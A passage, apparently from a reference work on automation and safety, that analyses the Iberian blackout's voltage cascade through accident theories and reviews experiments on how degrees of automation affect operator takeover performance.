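As an illustration, suppose that every plant ran at a power factor of 0.98. The angle is then about 11.5 degrees and tan φ is about 0.203. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, so they would have absorbed less reactive power by

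500 × 0.203 ≈ 100 Mvar

The true figure could be smaller, because plants were allowed to run closer to a power factor of 1, where they absorb no reactive power. Either way, the change did not depend on what the grid needed. A plant that controlled its voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose, regardless of its output.

### The last 84 seconds

At 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV, well inside Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. The table lists the events that followed, using times and quantities from ENTSO-E and the trade magazine POWER.

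| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltages start to rise at many points as renewable plants reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 77 to 78 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
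| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When they disconnected, that absorption stopped at once, and the voltage at the nearby transmission substation rose from about 418 to 424 kV. The loss of their active power also reduced the flow on the lines, so the lines absorbed less reactive power.

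Albustami and Taha describe how such a disconnection can spread. In simplified form, losing one plant triggers the relay at another if

S × Q > M

Q is the absorption lost, in Mvar, and S is the rise in voltage at the second plant for each Mvar lost. M is the second plant's margin, the difference between its present voltage and the voltage at which its relay disconnects it. If the second plant also disconnects, its absorption is lost and the remaining plants' margins shrink. This continues until other equipment absorbs enough reactive power to stop it.

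Spain's voltage margins were already small. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV networks below 420 kV, but Spain allowed 435 kV. Some Spanish generators were required to stay connected only up to that same voltage. Many relays were also set to disconnect plants sooner than the rules permitted, some with no time delay. At least ten disconnections broke the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), although the panel could not establish what caused most of the early ones.

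The control room could not see some of these margins. A relay often measures the voltage inside a plant's own network, across a transformer from the transmission grid. The transformer's ratio can be adjusted in steps called taps, but automatic tap changers typically wait tens of seconds before they move. Red Eléctrica inferred that the taps at Granada were still in positions chosen for the earlier low voltages, so the voltage inside the plant's network became too high while the transmission voltage was acceptable. This is an observability problem like the petrol tank's, because the transmission reading could be the same whether a relay was safe or about to trip.

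Rooftop solar panels were even harder to track. Neither the transmission nor the distribution companies could monitor or control most of these small installations. Data from two manufacturers showed the panels' inverters, the devices that connect them to the grid, disconnecting as the voltage rose.

### Too late for a takeover

About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators had begun reconnecting reactors when the voltage started to recover at 12:22, and ENTSO-E credits this with helping to stabilise the voltage for the next ten minutes. To use the rest, they had to decide which reactors to connect and then switch them manually. From 12:32, they had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection, during which the transmission voltage gave little reason for alarm, and then 27 seconds before the collapse. This was too little time to detect the problem, diagnose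 it, decide what to do and act.

Albustami and Taha report that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power continuously and automatically could have limited the voltage by then. Such equipment includes generators with voltage regulators, suitably controlled direct-current links, and electronic devices called STATCOMs. Spain had one STATCOM on its transmission grid.

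The operators had tried to get more of this capacity. After the second oscillation, they asked power companies how quickly gas plants in the south could start. The fastest needed an hour and a half, and Red Eléctrica scheduled it for 2 p.m.

The operators may also have been changing the grid faster than their software could analyse it. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. Programs that check whether a grid could survive the next failure commonly run every five to fifteen minutes, so their results would have been out of date. EPRI did not know which programs Red Eléctrica used or what they showed, so this explanation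 for a gap in the operators' understanding is plausible but not established.

### Load shedding that worked as designed

Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, a protection system that disconnects customers in stages when the grid's frequency drops. When customers use more power than generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Removing some of the demand restores the balance.

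The frequency fell as plants disconnected, which triggered load shedding. According to Red Eléctrica, this disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at 49.5 cycles per second, then more pumps, then industrial and other customers. The panel confirmed that the equipment met its requirements. But disconnecting customers also reduces the current in the lines, which raises the voltage. The plants were disconnecting because of overvoltage, so load shedding, which was correcting for a shortage of power, may have made the overvoltage worse.

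The direct-current link to France made the generation shortage worse. Operators had set it to constant power half an hour earlier to help damp the first oscillation, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW as the frequency collapsed.

The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some people publicly blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in speed, but in the simulations Spain and Portugal fell out of step even with much more of it.

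### How unexpected the blackout was

Several elements of the Iberian blackout were familiar, although the collapse of the whole system was described as the "first of its kind". On 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in southwestern Spain rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 435 kV, and relays disconnected some equipment. On the morning of the blackout, relays disconnected two railway transformers near Zaragoza during another rapid voltage rise. Red Eléctrica later called that incident a prelude to what may have happened elsewhere. Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, overvoltage also led to a blackout in North Macedonia, which ENTSO-E investigated in *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026).

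Red Eléctrica had already proposed that renewable plants should control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator's approval. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

The companies involved disagree about who left the grid short of voltage control. Red Eléctrica blames conventional power stations that did not absorb the reactive power they were supposed to. EPRI says the system depended on too few of them. One of the two generators that Red Eléctrica had scheduled to support the southwest became unavailable the night before. The company did not replace it, which left fewer large voltage-controlling generators running than on any earlier day of 2025. Both accounts come from interested parties, since Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest power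 companies, paid for EPRI's review. The panel's findings partly support each side. Several conventional generators matched the required reactive power in less than 75% of samples, but the rules set no response time and no financial penalty for falling short.

People knew about most of the individual weaknesses, but nobody had prepared for them to combine. A remedy for oscillations used up the voltage margin, plants that disconnected then caused others to disconnect, and the last safeguard was designed for a different problem. Several theories try to explain why accidents happen this way.

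### Perrow: complex interactions and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known of these theories after studying Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. On an assembly line, a fault at one station affects the next in an obvious way. In a system with complex interactions, parts that seem unrelated affect each other through shared equipment, physical proximity or feedback, and operators may not be able to see or understand what is happening. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so people cannot pause the process or improvise a substitute.

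Perrow argued that small failures occur in every system, and that where interactions are complex, these failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody anticipated. Tight coupling lets them spread before anyone can understand what is happening. He called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the nature of the system, however rare it is. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds more possible interactions.

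Perrow also thought that complex interactions call for decentralised control, so that the people closest to a problem can investigate and improvise, but that tight coupling calls for central control and immediate obedience to procedures worked out in advance. He did not believe an organisation could do both, and recommended abandoning nuclear power.

Much of the Iberian blackout fits this description. Lines and exports affected both the voltage and the oscillations, and rooftop panels affected flows hundreds of kilometres away. The coupling was extremely tight, with three large groups of disconnections in 21 seconds. Load shedding, a safety device, interacted unhelpfully with the fault.

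But Perrow's own chart of industries placed power grids among systems with tight coupling and fairly simple, linear interactions. The placement may have been reasonable in 1984, when far fewer companies and controllers helped run a grid, or it may have been wrong even then. The theory includes no measurement that would settle this, because Perrow placed industries on the chart by judgement.

This is the main reason critics consider the theory hard to test. A serious accident in a complex, tightly coupled system seems to confirm it, while a long period without one can be explained by the rarity of such accidents. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins also argued that few accidents meet Perrow's definition, and that poor management and neglected warnings explain even Three Mile Island better than the theory does. Hopkins's objection also applies to the blackout in Spain. Relays with incorrect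 settings and generators that absorb too little reactive power are ordinary deficiencies, which inspectors could have found one by one. The panel's simulations suggest that correcting the reactive power reserve might have been enough to prevent this blackout. Perrow could reply that another combination of failures would eventually have caused a different blackout, and evidence from a single accident cannot refute that.

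The theory is more useful as a warning to look for actions that affect two problems at once and for processes that leave no time for a person to intervene. Engineers could have looked for both in Spain before the blackout.

### The reply from high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Californian power company Pacific Gas and Electric. All ran hazardous, closely linked operations with few serious accidents.

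The researchers found that these organisations trained constantly, kept spare people and equipment, and encouraged staff to report mistakes. The organisations also seemed to have found a way around Perrow's dilemma. Decisions normally followed the chain of command, but when the pace of work increased, authority moved to whoever had the relevant experience. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who noticed a hazard could stop a landing.

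Emery Roe and Paul Schulman later extended this work to the control room of California's grid. In *High Reliability Management* (2008), they described operators who kept the power on through rapid changes by improvising from a range of options. Reliability depended on having enough options for the conditions. The situation was most precarious when conditions changed quickly and few options were left. Operators then had to make quick fixes, which could create new problems.

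Spain's control room was close to that situation by midday. Operators could still switch lines and reactors, but each action shifted the voltage. Starting a gas plant would have been more useful, but it would have taken too long. This research explains the danger better than an account of the final minute alone because it covers the hours in which the operators ran out of options.

It is also unclear why the operators did not act sooner. EPRI's reviewers listened to recorded calls between Red Eléctrica and a distribution company in which grid operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south. The operators mentioned the market's order of bids, from cheapest to most expensive, as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether they thought they had the authority to override it, whereas a sailor who can stop a landing knows he has that authority. EPRI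 also suggests that staff may have become used to voltages outside the limits because earlier episodes had ended harmlessly. The pipeline staff at Marshall had similarly become used to leak alarms.

Good organisation has limits, however. EPRI points out that experienced operators formed their expectations on grids with mostly conventional generators, and that ordinary training simulators cannot reproduce the behaviour of today's grids. Staff cannot easily practise for a kind of collapse that has never happened. After 12:32:57, manual switching would have been too slow regardless of who had the authority to order it.

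The evidence from high-reliability research is also limited, because the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records and so could not show whether less successful organisations had the same habits. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined another system with a good record, the control of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous near-accidents, some involving the safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than high-reliability theory did.

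### Leveson: control with a wrong process model

Nancy Leveson, whose proposed autopilot repair Rushby tested, offers a more practical way to analyse an accident. In her model, set out in a 2004 paper and in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), safety is a control problem. A system is safe while it stays within certain limits, such as a maximum voltage. Controllers at every level, from relays to operators, managers and regulators, are supposed to keep it there, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate.

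If a controller's process model is wrong or incomplete, the controller may omit a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time, or stop too early or too late, even if no part breaks. Leveson therefore distinguishes reliability from safety, since equipment can do exactly what its designers specified and still contribute to an accident. Spain's load shedding was reliable in that it worked as specified.

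The table applies Leveson's model to the blackout. The assignments are an interpretation of the published facts and do not come from her or the panel.

| Controller | What it acted on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operators | An agreed response to oscillations between regions | The first oscillation came from equipment at a plant |
| Renewable plants at fixed power factor | Their own active power | The voltage of the grid |
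| Overvoltage relays | The voltage inside the plant | The effect of a disconnection on other plants |
| Load-shedding relays | Falling frequency | The high voltage |
| Direct-current link | An order to carry 1,000 MW | Spain's shortage of power |

The first row needs some explanation. Swings between regions are natural to a large grid, and changing the flows and connections helps to damp them. A forced oscillation has a source that keeps driving it, so the direct remedy is to find that source. In the investigation afterwards, Red Eléctrica traced the 0.63-cycle oscillation to a solar plant in Badajoz province, probably to a fault in its controls. At the time, operators applied the measures they had, which raised the voltage and did not address the source. The panel considers the measures successful in damping the oscillations. EPRI is more sceptical, because oscillations kept returning.

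Leveson's model is more useful than Perrow's for deciding what to change, because each row identifies a missing measurement, rule or connection between controllers. It also covers the regulator, whose compliance test counted samples over an hour and could not detect a slow response to a sudden change.

It is less convincing as a complete explanation. A relay with one threshold barely has a process model, and with hindsight an analyst can find something missing from almost any controller's model. The operators' model was also right in important respects. They were reconnecting reactors and had asked for more plants, so they evidently understood that voltage control was weak. For much of the final half hour, they lacked effective ways to act on what they knew.

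### Ashby: enough responses for the disturbances

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the general form of that problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady while disturbances push it around. Suppose that there are D possible disturbances and the regulator has R possible responses. If each disturbance would lead to a different outcome under any given response, then

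number of possible outcomes ≥ D ÷ R

To hold the outcome at a single value, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

For example, suppose the voltage may rise by 10 kV, fall by 10 kV or stay the same, and an operator can either connect a reactor that lowers it by 10 kV or do nothing. The operator can cancel the rise but not the fall. With three disturbances and two responses, there are at least 3 ÷ 2 outcomes, which rounds up to two. Even a highly skilled operator cannot reduce that number without a third response, such as disconnecting a reactor that is already in service.

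The Spanish operators had many responses on paper, but how many they could use depended partly on the time available. They could start a gas plant if they had two hours, and switch lines and reactors if they had several minutes. In the final 38 seconds, they could do nothing useful themselves, and little automatic equipment was able to respond.

The other was that the operators needed to increase damping without raising the voltage, but their responses, connecting lines and reducing exports, raised both. Conventional plants with suitable controls could have improved damping and absorbed reactive power, but the available gas plants were too slow to start. EPRI asked why Red Eléctrica did not turn to hydroelectric plants, many of which start quickly, and found no answer in the public reports.

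Ashby's law is a mathematical result that holds whenever its assumptions do, so the blackout does not test it. Counting responses in this way would probably have exposed the weakness beforehand, if someone had counted separately for each timescale and checked the side effects. The difficulty is in listing the disturbances, including their combinations. An analyst who had considered oscillations and overvoltage separately would have found an adequate response to each. The law also gives only the minimum range of responses needed. Shunt reactors that were still disconnected at 12:32 were suitable responses to high voltage, but they could not help unless someone or something connected them in time.

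### Too much automation or too little

One reading of the blackout is that the grid had come to depend on automatic equipment that nobody saw as a whole. Thousands of inverters, relays and tap changers each followed local rules. Different companies chose the settings, many of which the control room operators did not know. A malfunction in one plant's automatic controls probably started the first oscillation, and automatic relays then carried out the cascade. On this view, Spain's problem resembles BHP's, where nobody had examined the brake systems together.

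Several of the panel's recommendations address this problem. T&D World reports that the panel wants better detection of oscillations, with early warnings, and protection settings that match what equipment can withstand. It also wants small solar installations to stay connected when voltage rises, and grid companies to check after every unexpected disconnection whether the plant met its requirements. ENTSO-E also lists closer coordination and data exchange between generators, distribution companies and grid companies.

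The opposite reading is that Spain had automated too little. Automatic equipment disconnected plants, but much of the equipment that could have held the voltage down was manual or did not respond to voltage. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the causes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple* (2026), Miguel de Simón Martín, an engineering professor at the University of León, notes that manual operation of the reactors could not keep up with events.

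Practice elsewhere supports this second reading. France's grid company switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the grid did not collapse.

The panel also recommends that plants control voltage wherever possible, and that grid companies consider coordinating this control automatically across a zone or from the centre. It calls for a mix of switched equipment and devices that adjust continuously, and for defence plans that can respond to fast changes in voltage. Spain had already changed its rules on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants contribute to voltage control, pv Europe reported, though the change was expected to take months to implement.

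The case for more automation is much stronger for the last 84 seconds. Even with a perfect display of every relay's margin, an operator could not have switched reactors fast enough, while the simulations indicate that more reactive power could have stopped the cascade. The lack of an overall view matters more for the preceding hours. With a reliable estimate of those margins, operators could have seen that each measure against the oscillations was bringing plants closer to disconnection, and they might have called for conventional plants earlier.

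Albustami and Taha have developed a program that makes such an estimate. It calculates how a possible event would change the voltage at each relay, and flags plants for which it lacks enough data to rule out a disconnection. In tests on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, no plant it classified as safe disconnected within the period examined. The program needs the relay settings or bounds on them, and Spain's investigators had trouble obtaining some of that information even after the blackout.

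Automating voltage control without this knowledge would repeat part of the problem. Automatic reactor switching needs careful design because devices that respond to the same voltage rise can overcorrect or work against each other. Plants with badly coordinated voltage controls could do the same. Spain needed more automatic voltage control and someone with the authority and data to check how all the controls would act together.

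## What experiments show about automation and operator performance

If Spain automates more of its voltage control, its operators may become less able to cope when that automation fails, as Bainbridge's argument implies. We cannot tell from accident reports whether this happens, because investigators seldom find a matching event handled by a crew with less automation. Experimenters can create the comparison by giving similar people the same task with different amounts of automation, and then making the automation fail.

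### Comparing degrees of automation

The degree of automation is how much a machine does of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting in a task. On an oil pipeline, a computer could collect pressure readings, calculate that oil is missing, recommend a shutdown and close the valves. It can do more or less at each stage. At the deciding stage, for example, it might list several options, recommend one, or choose one and go ahead unless the operator objects.

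Researchers can describe a system by its level of automation at each of the four stages. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if its level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. On a scale from 0 to 2, a system at (2, 2, 1, 0) ranks above one at (2, 1, 0, 0). Systems at (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2) can't be ranked against each other, because one automates the analysis and the other the decisions and actions. The degree of automation gives only an order, so a system with rank 3 isn't three times as automated as one with rank 1.

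Most of these experiments measure some of the following:

- Routine performance: how well the person and the automation do the task together while the automation works.
- Failure performance: how well the person copes when the automation stops or makes a mistake, often measured as speed or accuracy after a takeover.
- Workload: how demanding the task is, according to a questionnaire or to how well the person does a second task at the same time.
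- Situation awareness: how well the person knows what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. A common method is to freeze the simulation and ask about its current state.

Poor situation awareness is close to what this reference calls an understanding gap.

### The early experiments

In the 1990s, Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* described several jobs as "out-of-the-loop", including deciding whether to intervene in a process, watching for a critical event, and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions. As the title suggests, they favoured intermediate levels of automation, which leave the operator some of the work.

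In an experiment that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, participants made navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice. The researchers varied the system's role across five levels, from giving no help to making the decisions itself. Then the system failed and the participants had to decide unaided. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to make their first decisions. They had perceived the basic information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from actively working out decisions to passively watching the system make them.

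David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley tested the same idea in 2000 with a simulated remote-controlled robot that handled nuclear material. They compared levels of automation between manual control and full automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it lowered operators' awareness and made them worse at controlling the robot after a failure.

### Combining 18 experiments

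Not every experiment gave this result, and most were small. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. They searched for work published since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects in a usable form, so the team worked with ranks. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

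τ = (C − D) ÷ √(P × Q)

C is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. P is the number of pairs with different degrees of automation, and Q is the number with different results. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, whose results do not differ. Then C = 2, D = 0, P = 3 and Q = 2, so τ = 2 ÷ √6, or about 0.82. τ is 1 when the measure always rises with automation and −1 when it always falls.

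| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a takeover | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

This pattern became known as the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the scores for takeover performance and awareness were both −0.84. In the telerobot experiment, the scores were +0.32 for routine performance, −0.41 for takeovers and −0.63 for awareness.

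Automation's benefit to routine performance is well supported, but the evidence for its costs is thinner. For takeovers, the team reported a p-value of 0.03, meaning that if automation had no effect, an average at least this far below zero would occur about 3% of the time. The test was one-sided, counting only results in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Both experiments in which awareness rose with automation were by Endsley and Kaber, who had done much to establish the idea that automation reduces awareness. The workload result is weaker than reported, because the published test statistic corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11, not the printed 0.056.

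Ranks also discard the size of an effect. With two conditions, the score can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a large one. A real effect that a small experiment fails to detect counts as zero.

### Where the loss seems to begin

The meta-analysis's most useful claim for designers comes from six experiments that compared automation that only informed people with automation that also chose or carried out actions. In these experiments, the average for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the average for takeovers fell to −0.90. The team suggested that choosing actions helps people understand the system, which helps them when they have to take over. They also doubted that a medium degree of automation is always best, since each increase seemed to bring some risk.

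The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears. According to the scores for individual experiments, only two of the six measured takeovers, with scores of −0.82 and −1.00. Both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch published one in 2011 and the other, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, in 2012.

In the 2011 experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. Half had an aid that diagnosed faults, and half had one that also carried out the response once they approved it. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and nobody had an aid in the first or last. The students identified 92% of faults correctly in the first block, over 98% with an aid, and 96% in the last block. Diagnostic accuracy remained high after the aid was removed, but the researchers reported a greater risk of poor performance.

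*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) adds some support for the boundary. In a simulated weapon release, pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the release to them than when it did everything. The study measured how quickly they responded while the automation was on, but not whether they would have caught a misidentified target, which was the problem the Patriot crews faced.

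### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that these results apply to complex work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Contrary to prediction, the three of those four that measured awareness showed no effect on it, and the only one that measured takeovers, with air traffic controllers, showed no effect on them.

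The critics also question the idea that automation comes in degrees. Several airlines adopted fixed levels of cockpit automation and then abandoned them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fit a single scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

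In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four simulator studies of nuclear plant operation. Only the two 2002 studies directly compared degrees of automation.

| Study | What varied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Six scenarios, which experts had classified by automation and complexity | Different ways of counting automatic activity could justify almost any classification |
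| 2002, France | How much of a procedure the computer handled | Routine work was more efficient; no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload |
| 2002, Norway | The same, from manual work through three degrees of automation | Awareness rose; no effect on workload or failure performance |
| 2009 | Displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, all with high automation | The expected loss of performance did not appear |

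The 2009 study had no condition with less automation, so it cannot show what automation changed. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators supported it when something failed. The researchers screened the data and identified 17 probable cases in which operators had fallen out of the loop, against 127 in which they had not. Experts then examined the 17 cases and did not find the losses the researchers had expected.

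The French experiment also provides limited evidence because most of its participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the computerised procedures.

The main evidence is the Norwegian experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews each worked with all four degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. A computerised procedure system helped them test the plant's pressure relief system, and a valve failed to close during the test. With more automation, the crews handled the fault no worse and had higher awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore warned designers against applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

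### Was it a fair test?

In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested their prediction, which concerns what happens when the automation itself disappears or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, kept working. An aid that still works might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

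This objection is strong, and Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier article supports it. Its table lists this experiment's task result under routine performance and leaves the column for takeovers blank. Endsley, who otherwise largely agrees with Wickens, thinks the valve was a reasonable test because automation often has problems when the equipment it controls fails. The autopilot on Flight 006 also did not break, but it hid the effects of the engine failure. Nothing suggests that the procedure system hid the valve failure.

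The study also measured awareness in an unusual way, by asking operators to rate how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues argue that someone can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators answered the questionnaire at the end of each scenario, when a crew might have worked out what had happened. Higher scores therefore do not show that more automation narrowed the understanding gap at the moment of the fault.

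The experiment also had only eight crews, so it would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions only about a quarter of the time. Every scenario involved an open valve, so crews had reason to expect one after the first scenario. The 2019 paper reported no measure of routine performance, although the lumberjack effect is a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails.

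The operators' own ratings did fit the prediction, showing a statistically significant rise in out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues object that the 2019 paper gave these ratings little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning had acknowledged in 2018 that the ratings supported the lumberjack effect, but operators who feel out of the loop do not necessarily perform badly.

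In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five criticisms and kept their conclusion. They are right that evidence from students does not establish an effect in licensed crews. But their experiment does not show that the effect is absent, mainly because the automation never failed. Wickens and colleagues similarly consider it an open issue whether the effect applies to complex real work.

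### Air traffic control experiments in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have tested many more people, though still mostly students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic. Half had an aid that highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, but they had to judge which pairs would come too close. The others had automation that resolved these conflicts itself. Both kinds of automation missed the same six of 30 conflicts over 90 minutes.

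Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve a missed conflict, but they did not miss significantly more conflicts. The delay is consistent with the lumberjack effect, but the researchers did not measure awareness, so they could not test the usual explanation for the effect.

Students also became less likely to resolve a missed conflict as their workload rose above their own average, by a factor of 1.75 for each point on a ten-point scale. Leaving operators more manual tasks may keep them involved, but overloading them makes them less able to take over.

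Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simpler aid can help people notice when a more powerful one fails, in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*. They divided 192 participants into four groups. One had only highlighting, one had only automatic conflict resolution, and two had both. The automation failed once. In one group with both aids, only the automatic resolution failed, and in the other, both failed.

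When automatic resolution failed, people who also had working highlighting noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. Compared with the group that had automatic resolution alone, the miss rate was 15 points higher when both aids failed together and 42 points higher among people who had only highlighting and lost it.

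This last result does not fit a simple version of the lumberjack effect, because the failure of the less automated system was much easier to miss. People seem to have relied on the highlighting to show them where to look, much as FirstEnergy's operators relied on their alarms. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment also used highlighting, but it failed six times, so they had more chance to learn that it missed conflicts. That may explain part of the difference between the experiments, though neither tested this explanation.

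The figures also suggest when a second aid is worth adding. Let q be the share of failures of the automatic resolution in which the highlighting fails too. On average, adding highlighting changes the miss rate by

15q − 8(1 − q) percentage points

This is negative, which means an improvement, when q is below 8 ÷ 23, or about 35%. The threshold would differ in real work, and this calculation ignores the faster detection. If both aids depend on the same sensor or data, q could be close to 100%.

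A 2026 experiment, *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, used denser traffic, with more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts to solve at once. Participants worked for eight minutes in each of three conditions: high automation, ordinary tools, and high automation that malfunctioned. The ordinary tools never malfunctioned, so this design cannot show whether a higher degree of automation made malfunctions harder to handle.

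### Experts

Experts know more than students about how a plant behaves and which readings to doubt. This knowledge could protect them, but long experience with reliable automation could also make them trust it more. The existing experiments with professionals are too few, and most are too small, to separate these possibilities. The drone study that Jamieson and Skraaning cite as contrary evidence had six participants.

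Accidents such as Flight 006 show only that experienced crews can be affected too. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has tried to address the difference between novices and professionals in its research. After three baseline experiments at its test facility, it decided to test formerly licensed operators on two kinds of simulator to see whether the findings held more widely. The same approach would work for studying the lumberjack effect, provided that the procedure system itself gave wrong advice in some runs.

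### Rare failures

In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the automation failed about every 15 minutes, whereas a control room operator may go years without a serious failure. Researchers can make failures rarer by having only one per participant, as Bowden and colleagues did, but each participant then provides only one observation, so the experiment needs many participants. Few laboratories could recruit 192 licensed operators for such an experiment.

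Laboratory experiments also tend to test a narrow range of automation failures. Skraaning and Jamieson quote Shayne Loft, a co-author of both 2025 experiments, as admitting that most studies, including Loft's own, give participants a fixed number of random failures. Participants can learn how often the automation fails but not the conditions in which it does. Loft has seen operators in aviation and defence learn to predict when they will need to intervene. Skraaning and Jamieson also cite a review of research on automated driving in which only two studies used systemic failures. This category includes automation hiding a failed component, as it did on Flight 006.

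Even a reliable lumberjack effect would not tell a company how much to automate. Suppose that a higher degree of automation saves an amount G on each operation that goes normally, and adds a loss L on each one in which the automation fails. If it fails in a fraction p of operations, the extra automation pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

or, rearranged, when p is less than G ÷ (G + L). With a saving of $100 and an added loss of $10 million, the automation must fail less than about once in 100,000 operations. The meta-analysis indicates that G and L are probably both positive, but ranks cannot supply their sizes. A company would need to estimate them for its own plant, and L is especially hard to estimate from failures that have never happened.

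### Control at a distance

Several of the 18 experiments simulated remote control of systems including a telerobot, drones and a robotic arm in space. But the researchers compared degrees of automation, not distances, so their results do not show whether being remote makes it harder for operators to take over.

Distance could leave operators with only their displays, as Bowden and colleagues' participants were when the highlighting failed. It can also leave them less time to respond. A 12-second delay would have made no difference at Marshall, where the staff had hours, but it is almost half of the 27 seconds between the first large disconnection in Spain and the collapse.

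A direct test would need four groups, with low and high automation both beside the machine and far from it. Researchers could then calculate

(remote, high − remote, low) − (local, high − local, low)

where each term is the average takeover time for that group. If high automation added 12 seconds locally and 30 seconds remotely, the result would be 18 seconds, the extra delay that comes from combining automation with distance. Without such a test, a designer who adds a network delay from one study to a takeover delay from another is assuming that this figure is zero.

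## Design, training and regulation that reduce the gap

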